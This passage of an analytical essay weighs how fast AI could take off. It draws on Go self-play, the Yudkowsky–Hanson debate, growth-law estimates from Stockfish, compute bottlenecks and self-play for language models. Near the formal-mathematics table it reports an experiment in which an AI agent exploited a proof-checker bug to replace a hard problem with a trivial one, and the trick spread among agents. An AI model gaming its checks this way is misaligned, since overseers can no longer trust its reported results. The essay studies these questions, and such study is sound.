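DeepMind's work contains one small exception to this division of labour. Before the 40-day run, an automatic procedure adjusted the search settings using the network from the three-day run, so the first program's output helped to improve how the second one learned. But people had built the procedure and chosen which settings it could adjust, and the second program's network still started from random play.

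Self-play is a good model of how a system can improve quickly once people have found an effective learning method, but it provides little evidence about how quickly a system could find better methods itself.

### Yudkowsky and Hanson on AlphaGo Zero

Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson had been debating since 2008 whether one AI system could suddenly outgrow the rest of the world. Hanson expected AI to depend on accumulated knowledge and on components from many companies, which would prevent any single project from getting far ahead. Yudkowsky thought AlphaGo Zero was evidence against this view.

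He emphasised that the program had discarded centuries of human Go knowledge and become stronger as a result. Silver and colleagues' experiment supports him on Go. They trained a second network of the same design on human games. This network was stronger at first and better at predicting human moves, but the self-taught program was beating it within 24 hours. AlphaGo Zero's designers did still give it the rules and the symmetries of the board, and Wu found that adding some Go-specific information significantly improved KataGo's learning.

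The evidence from language models on this premise is mixed. Human knowledge has been essential to their broad abilities, but they learn it from enormous amounts of human writing, without anyone having to enter it by hand. Hanson had seen promise in Cyc, a project to build AI from a huge database of hand-coded facts, while Yudkowsky thought it was almost worthless. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, which scores the two men's predictions from 2008 to 2013, gives this point clearly to Yudkowsky.

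Yudkowsky also argued that DeepMind had pulled far ahead of everyone else, because either Google had special chips or DeepMind had rare expertise. This lead did not last. Wang and colleagues report that ELF OpenGo, a program built outside DeepMind, won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals. Within two years of DeepMind publishing AlphaGo Zero, Wu had trained a stronger program than ELF OpenGo using fewer than 30 graphics cards. But DeepMind had published its method, and a laboratory that kept a similar discovery secret might stay ahead for longer.

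The later history of AI also supports Hanson on this point. Yudkowsky expected AI projects to use such different designs that an improvement to one would rarely help another. Hanson expected designs to converge, as they have in other technologies. Most leading systems now use transformers, so an improvement to the transformer can help with language, speech and images, and competitors can adopt it. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* judges that Yudkowsky was clearly wrong here.

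Yudkowsky's remaining premise was that Go programs had improved extremely quickly without improving themselves. Hanson did not dispute the speed, but replied that AI had often advanced rapidly in narrow areas while progress averaged over all areas had been slow. He estimated that AI might need centuries to match human abilities across the economy at past rates. Language models have since improved rapidly across many subjects at once, so Yudkowsky was right that fast, broad gains do not require recursive self-improvement, and Hanson's estimate now looks far too long.

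But hardware has contributed much more to these gains than Yudkowsky expected. He had estimated in the earlier debate that a 2008 desktop computer could probably run a mind about as intelligent as a human's. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* reports that the computation used in AI training doubled every six months from 2012 to 2020, an increase of about 65,000 times. It therefore sides with Hanson on whether hardware or algorithms would matter more. KataGo's gain in efficiency shows that algorithms can matter a great deal too.

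Hanson's main reply was that AlphaGo Zero was one more simple general tool. Computer scientists already had many such tools, including methods for sorting lists and fitting a line to data, and each was superhuman at its own task. He argued that broad ability would require complicated combinations of many tools, so one more was little evidence of a coming takeoff. He added that the human brain, the best available example of a broadly capable system, appeared to be complex.

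*Learning to Play* calls AlphaZero the first program to show that one method could be both general and strong. But DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, so each trained program could play only one.

Language models are a more serious problem for Hanson's argument. A single trained network can translate, write programs and answer questions about medicine, without a separate component for each task. One reader of the 2017 exchange suggested that Yudkowsky's view would gain support if AI systems kept getting more capable without getting more complex, and the networks behind language models have roughly followed this pattern. The products built on them are more complicated because they also rely on search engines, other software tools and several stages of training. Hanson appears to have been wrong about how many separate tools broad ability would need, but he was right to expect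 it to require vast knowledge and computing power.

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* concludes that Hanson's predictions were probably a little better overall. That is a reasonable reading of the predictions it examines, but it settles less about takeoff than it seems to. Hanson better predicted how widely AI progress spreads while people do most of the research. No AI system has yet taken over that research completely, so neither man's prediction about what would happen next has been directly tested.

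### Why Christiano doubted the comparison with AlphaZero

In the 2021 discussion, Christiano conceded that a takeoff resembling AlphaZero's progress would be extremely fast, but he doubted that takeoff would look like that. He argued that AI systems improve gradually at most tasks, and that "make further AI progress, without human input" is a task on which researchers could measure them like any other. A system that would need two years to transform itself should therefore arrive before one that could do it within two hours.

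Yudkowsky agreed about the order but disagreed with Christiano about how long the gap between these systems would be. Christiano roughly guessed that the time a system would need to transform itself would halve each year. Going from two years to two hours takes about 13 halvings, so at that pace the gap would last about 13 years. The real gap would probably be shorter, because the earlier systems would speed up the research.

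He also expected people and AI working together to make faster progress than AI alone for some time, which would make the handover gradual. In the fastest takeoff he found plausible, AI would have no economic effect before it could fully replace human researchers. AI's output might double once a year until AI took over the research, after which the next doublings would take six months, then three. He thought this scenario unlikely but coherent.

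Yudkowsky replied that there might be a threshold below which a system could not improve itself at all. He said GPT-3, a language model from 2020, would not transform itself even if it had a billion times longer to think. Christiano agreed about GPT-3 but expected the first systems that could improve themselves to be very slow at it, while Yudkowsky thought they might be fast almost immediately.

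The history of self-play gives each of them some support. NeuroGo (1996) and the later program RLGO learned Go by playing against themselves, but they only reached a weak amateur level. AlphaGo Zero used the same basic idea and far surpassed every human player, after DeepMind added search to the training and used a much larger network and far more computing power. A feedback loop can therefore achieve little for two decades and then become very powerful, which is consistent with Yudkowsky's idea of a threshold.

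DeepMind moved from human data to pure self-play in stages. AlphaGo Lee already learned to judge positions from several rounds of its own games, and Master used almost the same algorithm as AlphaGo Zero but started from human games. Both were strong programs that still used human data. AI research in 2026 looks more like this intermediate stage than like a self-improvement loop that starts all at once, because AI systems write much of the code while people still choose most of the research directions.

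## Returns to research effort and the condition for accelerating progress

Recursive self-improvement accelerates progress only if the extra research effort that better AI provides outweighs the growing difficulty of finding further improvements. Economists compare the two with a simple growth law, and Stockfish is one of the few software projects with records detailed enough to fit the law.

### The growth law

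The economist Charles Jones introduced the law in 1995 to describe productivity growth. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, apply it to software:

(1/A)(dA/dt) = θ · A^(−β) · I^λ

Here *A* is software efficiency. If an engine can play as well as before with a quarter of the computation, its *A* has quadrupled. The left side of the equation is the growth rate of *A*. On the right, *I* is the research input at the time, such as the number of researchers or experiments under way.

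Doubling the research input multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ. If the exponent λ is below 1, twice as many researchers make less than twice as much progress, for example because they duplicate each other's work. Each doubling of efficiency divides the growth rate by 2^β, so a larger β means that improvements become harder to find more quickly. The constant θ sets the overall pace.

The returns to research effort are *r* = λ/β. If research input grows at a steady rate, efficiency can also grow steadily only if the rise in I^λ exactly offsets the fall in A^(−β), which happens when efficiency grows *r* times as fast as input. If *r* is 0.5, a project whose research input grows by 10 percent a year will eventually see its efficiency grow by about 5 percent a year.

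Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers. If its software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers, so *I* grows in proportion to *A*. Putting *A* in place of *I*, with θ adjusted for the units, gives

(1/A)(dA/dt) = θ · A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as *A* rises, so progress accelerates; if λ is smaller, the growth rate falls. The threshold is therefore *r* = 1. Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the previous one.

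Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, illustrates the threshold for accelerating progress with a toy model. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and doubling its efficiency takes two papers. The same computers can then run two AI researchers, but the next doubling takes more papers.

| AI researchers | Papers needed if each doubling takes 3 times as many | Months | Papers needed if each doubling takes 1.5 times as many | Months |
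|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| All doublings | | No limit | | 8 in total |

Progress slows if each doubling of efficiency takes more than twice as many papers as the last, because the number of researchers only doubles. If each takes less than twice as many, the doublings come faster and faster, and efficiency in the model becomes infinite after eight months. In a real system, some physical limit would end the acceleration before then. Improvements become harder to find in both cases. The slowing case corresponds to an *r* of about 0.6 and the accelerating case to about 1.7.

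### Fitting the law to Stockfish

Erdil and colleagues used Stockfish's ratings from 2013 to 2024. They converted ratings to efficiency by assuming that a lead of *d* Elo points is equivalent to having exp(*d*/142.987) times the computation, so a gain of 99 points doubles efficiency. They measured research input by the number of tests completed each day on Fishtest, the platform where Stockfish's developers try out proposed changes.

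The best fit had a β of 0.476, a λ of 0.392 and an *r* of 0.825. With these values, doubling the number of tests makes progress 31 percent faster, while doubling efficiency makes further progress 28 percent slower. If the number of tests grew in proportion to Stockfish's efficiency, progress would still slow slightly, with each doubling of efficiency taking about 1.06 times as long as the last.

The standard error of *r* is 0.15, so the estimate is only 1.2 standard errors below the threshold of 1. The Stockfish data are therefore weak evidence that progress slows, and *r* could still be above 1.

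A simpler method divides the annual growth rate of Stockfish's efficiency, 55 percent, by that of the number of tests, 23 percent. This gives a very different estimate of *r*, 2.4. The table compares the two estimates, using the same λ for both and assuming the first doubling takes a year.

| | *r* = 0.825 (fitted) | *r* = 2.4 (ratio of growth rates) |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of doubling research input on the pace | 31% faster | 31% faster |
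| Effect of doubling efficiency on the pace | 28% slower | 11% slower |
| Length of each doubling compared with the last | 1.06 times | 0.85 times |
| Time for ten doublings | 13.2 years | 5.4 years |
| Time for all doublings | No limit | 6.8 years |

The two cases might be hard to tell apart over the first few doublings, but small differences in the length of each doubling add up, so that one case leads to a gradual slowdown and the other to unlimited growth within seven years.

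The fitted estimate is more credible, because the ratio of growth rates equals *r* only once a project has settled into steady growth. By the fitted values, running 23 percent more tests each year would sustain efficiency growth of only about 19 percent a year. Most of the 55 percent growth would then be temporary, because improvements were easier to find in the project's early years. Later progress gives this some support. Stockfish's last three major releases gained at most about 43 Elo points a year, which converts to efficiency growth of 35 percent, although the comparison is rough because the project has changed how it tests its releases.

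Erdil and colleagues also found that a version of the model in which the number of tests had no effect fitted significantly worse (p = 0.004). This is stronger evidence than they found for the US economy as a whole, where they could not rule out that the usual measure of research input had no effect on productivity. But they did not correct for possible reverse causation. Programmers may run more tests when a line of work looks promising, which would bias the estimate in an unknown direction.

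### How the Elo conversion changes the result

Nobody measured Stockfish's efficiency directly on each date, so the estimate of its efficiency depends on how many Elo points a doubling of computation is worth. Using efficiency instead of playing strength therefore does not avoid the choice between Elo and other rating scales.

Suppose a doubling is worth fewer than 99 points. The same rating gain then represents more doublings of efficiency, and β shrinks in proportion while λ stays the same. Rescaling the fit in this way gives

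r = 0.825 × 99 / (Elo points per doubling)

The result reaches 1 at about 82 points per doubling. Erdil and colleagues did not make this calculation, which is only a rough check on their result. The table applies the calculation to several conversions. The Komodo figures come from fastgm's time-doubling matches.

| Source of the conversion | Elo per doubling | *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last |
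|---|---|---|---|
| Komodo, fastest games | 144 | 0.6 | 1.23 times |
| Erdil and colleagues | 99 | 0.8 | 1.06 times |
| Chess programs, 1957–2019 | 73 | 1.1 | 0.97 times |
| Komodo, slowest games | 51 | 1.6 | 0.90 times |

The historical figure of 73 comes from the slope of 242 Elo points per tenfold increase in computing power, and that slope includes some software progress. It is still reasonable enough to show how fragile the estimate is. Replacing 99 with 73 changes the result for Stockfish from slowing to accelerating progress, though the acceleration would be so slight that all the later doublings together would take over 30 times as long as the first.

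No single conversion can be right for the whole period, because a doubling of computation adds fewer points as engines become stronger and draw more often. If the conversion overstates the value of a doubling in recent years, it understates recent efficiency gains and makes *r* look too low. The standard error of 0.15 does not include this uncertainty.

### What the number of tests measures

Volunteers' computers run the test games between versions of Stockfish, so the number of tests measures donated computing more than researchers' thinking. Each test needs an idea from a programmer, so the count partly reflects the number of ideas, but not how good they were or how long they took.

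The number of tests on Fishtest leaves out some of the work behind Stockfish's progress. The idea for the neural network that Stockfish adopted in 2020 came from shogi and owed little to that number, so in the model the resulting leap can only be an unusually large random jump. The test count also excludes the training data that later came from Leela.

Estimates of *r*, the returns to research effort, depend on whose work is counted. A researcher could count only the people working on the best chess engines, or everyone who works on game-playing programs. In a young field, the narrow count usually grows much faster because it starts from almost nothing, so it gives a lower *r*. Erdil and colleagues discuss this problem and found no reliable way to decide which measure is right.

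Applying the threshold to Stockfish is also hypothetical, because Stockfish's progress never increased the research input behind it. The chess record can show how quickly improvements became harder to find, but not how much a better AI system adds to research.

### Estimates for other software and for AI research

Erdil and colleagues made rougher estimates for four other kinds of software, measuring research input by the number of people who published papers on each subject.

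| Field | Central estimate of *r* | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Amount of practice needed in reinforcement learning | 1.6 | 0.5–3.7 |
| Solvers for logic puzzles (Boolean satisfiability) | 3.5 | 1.3–6.9 |
| Linear programming, a method for planning with limited resources | 1.1 | 0.2–3.1 |

All four central estimates are above 1, but each relies on a single average rate of progress and broad prior assumptions. The range includes values below 1 in three of the four fields.

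Forethought gives the image-recognition result the most weight. It gives chess much less because, it says, the chess programs did not use deep learning, although Stockfish used a neural network for the last four years of the data. The chess result is less relevant mainly because it measures a different kind of research input. Forethought then raises its estimate for AI research because efficiency figures leave out the improvements developers make after a model's main training, and the new abilities that older models could not match with any amount of computation. Each of these could plausibly double *r*, so Forethought's best guess is between 1 and 4.

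These adjustments are informed guesses, and without them the estimate would be close to the threshold. Forethought also shows that takeoff speed depends on more than whether *r* crosses the threshold. Suppose software takes one month to double when AI first automates all the research. With an *r* of 0.7, the next doublings would take 41, 55 and 74 days. Progress would be slowing, but software would still improve about 30-fold in the first year. With an *r* of 3, the next doublings would take 19, 12 and 8 days.

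Forethought's examples assume that research effort loses nothing when more researchers work in parallel (λ = 1). Stockfish's λ was much lower. With a lower λ, progress is closer to steady exponential growth, so an explosion would build more slowly and a slowdown would be gentler.

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) separates two kinds of progress that Forethought combines. Efficiency is how much research AI gets done per unit of computation on tasks it can already do. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. In Tadepalli's model, progress accelerates only if the returns to research are above 1 for both. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit the overall pace, as in Amdahl's law. If only capability improves, AI takes on more tasks but has less computation for each.

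Tadepalli estimated capability from the length of the tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. This length has doubled every four to seven months. The estimated returns were 3.45 for capability (95 percent range 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (range 0.45 to 2.52). When Tadepalli ran simulations that varied all the uncertain figures, 49 percent of them ended in an explosion.

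That percentage mostly reflects uncertainty about how fast efficiency improves. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency gains ended in an explosion, compared with 85 percent of those in the fastest fifth. Stockfish's *r* corresponds to the efficiency half of Tadepalli's model. Chess has no equivalent of the capability half, because a chess engine never takes on new tasks.

### How close AI research is to the threshold

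These estimates ask what would happen if AI took over the research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether AI already adds enough to research for progress to sustain its own acceleration. Their condition multiplies three effects:

(efficiency gained from research effort) × (research effort gained from AI capability) × (AI capability gained from efficiency) > 1

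The paper sets the first factor, *r*, at 1 because software efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year. It measures capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests of AI models, and estimates the third factor at 6.5. For progress to accelerate, one extra point on the index would then have to raise research effort by at least 15 percent.

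This is the same threshold as in the growth law. An estimate of 6.5 means each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. If each point raised research effort by 15 percent, effort would roughly double whenever efficiency doubled, which is what the growth law assumes when AI does all the research.

The current productivity gain per point appears to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI had little proven effect on programmers' productivity. Anthropic's engineers later reported that Claude made them four times as productive, a compound gain of about 9 percent per point. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that progress was not yet sustaining its own acceleration. They think the fourfold figure is too high, which strengthens their conclusion. But they also expect the gain per point to be rising,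 so an average since early 2025 may understate the current gain.

The conclusion is sensitive to how fast software efficiency is growing. If each point raises research effort by 9 percent, each doubling of efficiency raises it by almost half, and *r* would have to exceed about 1.8 for progress to accelerate. If research effort still triples each year, published estimates of efficiency growth imply values of *r* both above and below that threshold.

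| Yearly gain in software efficiency | Implied *r* | Accelerating at 9 percent a point? |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.0 | No |
| 6 times | 1.6 | Not quite |
| 10 times | 2.1 | Yes |

The sixfold estimate comes from Ho and colleagues' *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025). Cunningham and colleagues used the threefold figure but also cited the tenfold one. All three values of *r* are ratios of growth rates. For Stockfish, this method gave 2.4, while the full fit gave 0.825. If the method overestimates *r* as much for AI research, *r* would be below 1 even with tenfold yearly gains.

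### Whether computing would hold research back

AI systems that do research need computers both to run on and to run experiments. If software improvements multiply the number of these AI researchers while the supply of computers stays fixed, the researchers may end up waiting for experiments to finish. Tadepalli's estimates don't account for this problem.

Suppose AI programmers could supply unlimited ideas for improving Stockfish, but volunteers donated no more computing and the number of tests stayed constant. By the fitted values, each doubling of efficiency would take 2^0.476, or about 1.39, times as long as the last, compared with 1.06 times if tests kept pace with efficiency. Better programmers could reduce the slowdown by choosing more promising changes to test, but the fit does not measure how much that would help.

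Some researchers expect greater research skill to go a long way toward making up for limited computing power. A careful scientist can design more informative experiments, or try an idea on a small model before paying for a large one. Others reply that important ideas eventually need a test at full scale. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to settle the question with data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They looked at how the laboratories' mix of staff and computing changed as computing became cheaper relative to wages.

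The first estimate suggests that computing and researchers can easily substitute for each other. When wages rose by 1 percent relative to the price of computing, the laboratories used about 2.6 percent more computing per employee. In that case, extra AI researchers could make up for a shortage of computing, and an explosion would depend on whether *r* is above 1.

Whitfill and Wu then measured computing by the number of experiments it could run at nearly the size of the best current models. Such experiments became more expensive as models grew, even though computing became cheaper. By this measure, staff could not replace experiments at all. An explosion would therefore require a negative β, meaning that improvements become easier to find as software gets better. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because progress would accelerate even with a fixed number of human researchers.

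The data cannot show which estimate is right, because there are only 27 observations and the laboratories do not publish how much computing they use for research. Whitfill and Wu assumed that research computing was always a third of training computing. This makes the number of large experiments constant by assumption, a serious weakness in an estimate of how that number affects research. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that about 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10 percent to final training runs. A different ratio would not bias the results if it stayed the same every year, but nobody outside the laboratories knows whether it did.

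Computing could also limit progress by restricting which software improvements are useful. Chess software showed signs of this, and Cunningham and colleagues cite similar evidence for language models. Efficiency in the main stage of training rose by a factor of about 1.5 a year for small models and 2.5 a year for the largest. If many improvements work only on larger computers, software progress would slow when computing stopped growing. But researchers may have found such improvements because they expected more computing every year. With a fixed supply, they would have more reason to look for improvements that work at the current scale.

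In a more direct test, the evaluation organisation METR measured how much AI agents could speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model, as they spent more money. Cunningham and colleagues report that the agents found cheap improvements quickly, but progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors kept finding improvements at an estimated cost of about $2,500 for each 1 percent of extra speed. The result comes from a single agent run on one small model, but it suggests that the returns to AI research effort could fall faster than the returns to human effort.

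### Limits on the speed and length of an acceleration

Even above the threshold, an improvement speeds up research only after a laboratory has tested it, built it into a new model and put that model to work. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) includes this delay in a model of how AI improvements feed back into research. It divides how much each gain adds to later research by how much harder further progress becomes, and improvements amplify themselves when this ratio is above 1. The delay limits how fast they can do so, however much effort goes into research. With a ratio of 2 and a six-month development cycle, for example, a small lead could double at most once every six months.

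In the same model, fast progress alone is poor evidence of an approaching explosion, because more money or more researchers can speed up progress without changing the ratio. Stockfish, for example, improved rapidly without doing any of its own research. Conversely, the progress of a system that has just crossed the threshold might at first look ordinary.

Sharing between projects can also push a whole field above the threshold when no single project is above it. An improvement at one laboratory helps a second, whose next improvement then helps the first. Stockfish's use of Leela's training data is a small example of this, although people carried it out.

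In Burtsev's model, an acceleration can also end, because progress becomes so difficult as a line of research approaches its limit that the ratio falls below 1 again. Cunningham and colleagues describe how this could happen within AI research. Software that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast, however many AI researchers work on it. If AI is good at improving only some parts of the training process, progress could speed up for a while and then slow as the other parts make up most of the cost.

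Ho and Whitfill (2025) argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that existing claims rest on weak data and poorly specified models, and that targeted experiments would do most to settle the debate. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing. This would be expensive with human researchers, but a laboratory could vary the amount of AI labour more cheaply. It could also ask its managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both. If doubling the researchers alone would add almost nothing, that would be some evidence that computing was already holding back the laboratory's research.

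## Which features of games open-ended work shares

Researchers struggle to measure the returns to AI research partly because research has nothing like a game's final score. A clear score is also one of the features that let programs learn games so quickly. So whether game records are a useful guide to takeoff depends on how many of these features other work shares.

The rules of Go are exact, and a computer can apply them with very little computation, so AlphaGo Zero could play millions of games in three days. Each game had an indisputable result, so the program needed no human judge. Its opponent was always about as strong as it was. Against a much stronger or weaker player, it would have lost or won every game, and the results would have contained little information about which moves were good.

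A Go player also chooses each move from a fixed set, at most 361 points on the board. Mistakes do no damage, so a program can start by playing at random, which would be unacceptable in a hospital or on a road. Everything about Go follows from its rules, so a program never has to wait for an experiment outside the computer.

The table gives rough judgements of how far five other kinds of work have these features. Formal mathematics here means writing proofs in a language that a computer can check, such as Lean.

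| Feature of games | Formal mathematics | Programming | AI research | Laboratory science | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact, almost free simulation | Yes | Mostly | Small experiments only | Rarely | No |
| Certain result | Yes, for proofs | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |
| Opponent at the learner's level | Imperfect substitute | Imperfect substitute | No | No | Only another program |
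| Fixed set of moves | Yes, within a proof | Yes, within a language | Mostly | No | No |
| Harmless failures | Yes | On an isolated computer | Mostly | Sometimes | Rarely |
| No outside experiments | Yes | Often | Needs computer experiments | No | No |

Formal mathematics comes closest to a game, but even there a proof that passes the checker may not solve the original problem. Lean checks only that a proof matches the formal statement, which may be a bad translation of the problem. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, started with 5,000 machine-translated problems and discarded about a third because a language model judged that translation errors had made them impossible to prove. Checking software can also have bugs. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents tried to prove conjectures at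 a simulated conference. One agent found a bug that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread to others, although some agents reported it.

Programming is rated only "partly" for its results because tests cover only the cases somebody thought to include, so a program can pass every test and still not work properly for its users.

In AI research, a small training run resembles a game in that it can finish in minutes and produce a score. But nobody can work out the result of a large run from a set of rules. The only way to simulate it exactly is to do the run, which may cost millions of dollars. A better score also does not prove that a model has become more capable in general.

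Laboratory science has to wait for physical processes. Genewein and colleagues point out that chemical reactions take a certain amount of time, and that nobody can simulate new organisms or long-term weather precisely enough to replace observation. Persuasion lacks almost every feature in the table. A program can practise arguing with a copy of itself, but the copy may react differently from a person, and nobody can return a real listener to the same state of mind for a second attempt.

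### Harder games as intermediate cases

Some games lack one or more of these features, and the programs that mastered them needed something beyond AlphaGo Zero's method.

In games with hidden information, such as poker and Stratego, a player who always does the same thing with the same cards or pieces becomes predictable. A program must learn how often to bluff, so instead of searching for the single best move, it looks for an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing theirs alone. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) explains that suitable self-play methods can solve any finite two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss, given enough computing power and memory. KataGo's weaknesses show that a real program can fall far short of that ideal.

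Real-time games such as StarCraft and Dota 2 offer so many possible actions that random play rarely leads to a sensible plan. AlphaStar's developers started from human games. OpenAI Five's developers used expert knowledge of Dota 2 to design extra rewards for progress during a game.

The guarantee for self-play no longer holds with more than two players. Self-play still worked in six-player poker, where players have little reason to cooperate. It worked less well in Diplomacy, where seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe and often need each other's support. Even in the "no-press" version, where players cannot talk, they signal their intentions through their moves. A player may control up to 17 units with an average of 26 possible orders each, so there are often more than 10^20 ways to play a turn.

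In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained a program called DORA to play this version without human data. It became superhuman in a two-player variant with the same map and rules, so the number of moves was not the main obstacle. In the seven-player game, a single program based on human play did extremely badly against six copies of DORA, but a single DORA also did poorly against six programs based on human play. DORA had apparently learned conventions that worked only among its own copies.

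The 2022 project solved this problem by keeping the program's play close to human play. Its program, Diplodocus, maximises

expected score − λ × KL(π ‖ τ)

where *π* is its own set of probabilities for each move, *τ* is the set a human would be likely to use, and KL measures how far apart the two are. A large λ keeps the program close to human habits, and a small one lets it pursue a higher score. If the other players' behaviour is fixed, the best choice gives each move a probability proportional to

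τ × exp(*Q*/λ)

where *Q* is the move's expected score. Suppose people choose move A 90 percent of the time and move B 10 percent, but B is worth 0.1 more. With a λ of 0.1, the program chooses B 23 percent of the time. With a λ of 0.02, it chooses B 94 percent of the time. Diplodocus models the other players with a range of λ values and uses a low one for its own moves, so it expects fairly human behaviour and exploits it.

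In a 200-game Diplomacy tournament with 62 people, each game had one program and six anonymous humans. Two versions of Diplodocus had the highest average scores among players with more than two games. Human data saved training time and also taught the program which conventions people follow, which it could not have discovered through more computing power alone.

The difficulty is more obvious in ordinary-language negotiation, because a program that learned to communicate only with its own copies would almost certainly not end up speaking English. Open-ended work similarly needs more human data the more its success depends on people. A formal proof is valid whatever conventions mathematicians follow, but software has to suit its users, and persuasion depends on how the listener reacts.

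### New problems and goals

A more basic objection to using games as a guide is that their goal never changes. Research produces new questions, and researchers have to decide which are worth answering, a kind of choice AlphaGo never had to make.

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, give this idea a precise form. They call a system open-ended if it keeps producing things that are both novel and learnable to some observer. Let ℓ(*t*, *T*) be the observer's expected error in predicting the system's *T*th product after studying the first *t*. The system is novel if, for any *t* and any later *T*, there is a still later product *T′* that is harder to predict:

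ℓ(*t*, *T′*) > ℓ(*t*, *T*)

It is learnable if studying more of its earlier products always makes a later one easier to predict:

ℓ(*t′*, *T*) < ℓ(*t*, *T*) for *t* < *t′* < *T*

A television showing random static is not open-ended, because a viewer soon learns that it is random, and what it shows later is no harder to predict. A television that keeps switching to unrelated channels is not open-ended either, because what it shows is novel but not learnable.

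Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo as open-ended by this definition, because people could learn from each version and still see new strategies in the next. Strictly speaking, it could qualify only for a limited time, since Go has a finite number of positions and play cannot improve once it is perfect. They also call AlphaGo narrow. The rules of Go make the search for new strategies manageable, and people find the results interesting largely because people invented the game.

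A larger set of tasks can postpone the limit. DeepMind's AdA learned in a simulated world with 25 billion possible tasks, yet its new abilities began to level off after about a month of training. The variety of tasks and the size of its network both limited it. Hughes and colleagues argue that a model trained on a fixed dataset cannot be open-ended either, because an observer could eventually learn everything in the data.

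This is a good argument against treating AlphaGo Zero as a complete model of research, but not against expecting rapid AI progress. Hughes and colleagues thought language models might be only a few steps from becoming open-ended. The objection to fixed data has also weakened. Genewein and colleagues report that training on generated tasks, often by trial and reward, has begun to use as much computation as general training on text, or more.

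In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that the methods behind game programs can extend to open-ended work. Silver led the AlphaGo project, and Sutton is a founder of reinforcement learning. They accept that earlier game-playing agents "did not leap the gap" from closed problems to reality, but they expect agents that learn from the consequences of their actions to go beyond human knowledge. They argue that a program that learns only from human ratings cannot discover a strategy that the raters fail to appreciate.

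Their main example is AlphaProof, DeepMind's program for formal mathematics. It started with about 100,000 human proofs and generated 100 million more using a proof checker. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* reports that AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. With the help of a geometry program and several days of computation, it reached silver-medal standard.

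Silver and Sutton suggest using real-world measurements as rewards for other work, such as exam results for a tutor or the strength of a new material for a scientific agent. A user could state a broad goal, and a neural network would combine relevant measurements into a reward and adjust it when the user was dissatisfied. This could supply something like a game's score, but experience would still be harder to gather than in Go. For example, an agent that used carbon dioxide levels to work on global warming, as they propose, would have only one atmosphere to observe, and its measurements would change over years. They also suggest planning with learned models of the world, which could replace some real trials, but an agent could then learn to exploit the model's errors.

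AlphaProof is strong evidence that the approach used to train game-playing AI works when a computer can check the result, which is where open-ended work most resembles a game. It is much weaker evidence about fields where checking is slow or disputed.

### Self-play for language models

Researchers have tried to give language models a matched opponent like AlphaGo Zero's. One copy of the model, or one role within it, sets problems and another solves them. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) describes systems that take this approach, such as Absolute Zero and R-Zero, which start without any human-written tasks. These systems produced early gains, but training tends to collapse if the system accepts bad problems or its feedback stops reflecting which answers are correct.

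R-Zero asks the solver each question several times and treats its most common answer as correct. If *p* is the share of answers that agree with it, the problem-setter's main reward is

1 − 2 × |*p* − 1/2|

The reward is highest when half the answers agree and zero when all of them do. It is meant to produce questions that are neither too easy nor too hard, like a game of Go against an equal opponent. A separate penalty discourages nearly identical questions.

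Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, ran R-Zero for 15 rounds with a small language model. Its accuracy on mathematics problems peaked at round 4 and declined from round 9. To find out why, they trained a separate small model to predict the text from each round and tested how much worse it predicted the next round's text. By round 3 the gap had fallen to zero, so each new round contained almost nothing that the previous one did not. *R-Diverse* (2026) describes a related problem, in which questions look different but require the same reasoning, or later rounds return to the same kinds of question.

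Reliable checking can prevent a collapse. In *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026), a model invented short Python programs and predicted what they would print. Before training, about 14 percent of its predictions were right. In some runs, a filter admitted only programs that ran successfully and printed the same result twice.

| What the solver's answers had to match | Accuracy with the filter | Accuracy without it |
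|---|---|---|
| Python's actual output | 71% | Under 1% |
| The model's other answers | 67% | Under 1% |

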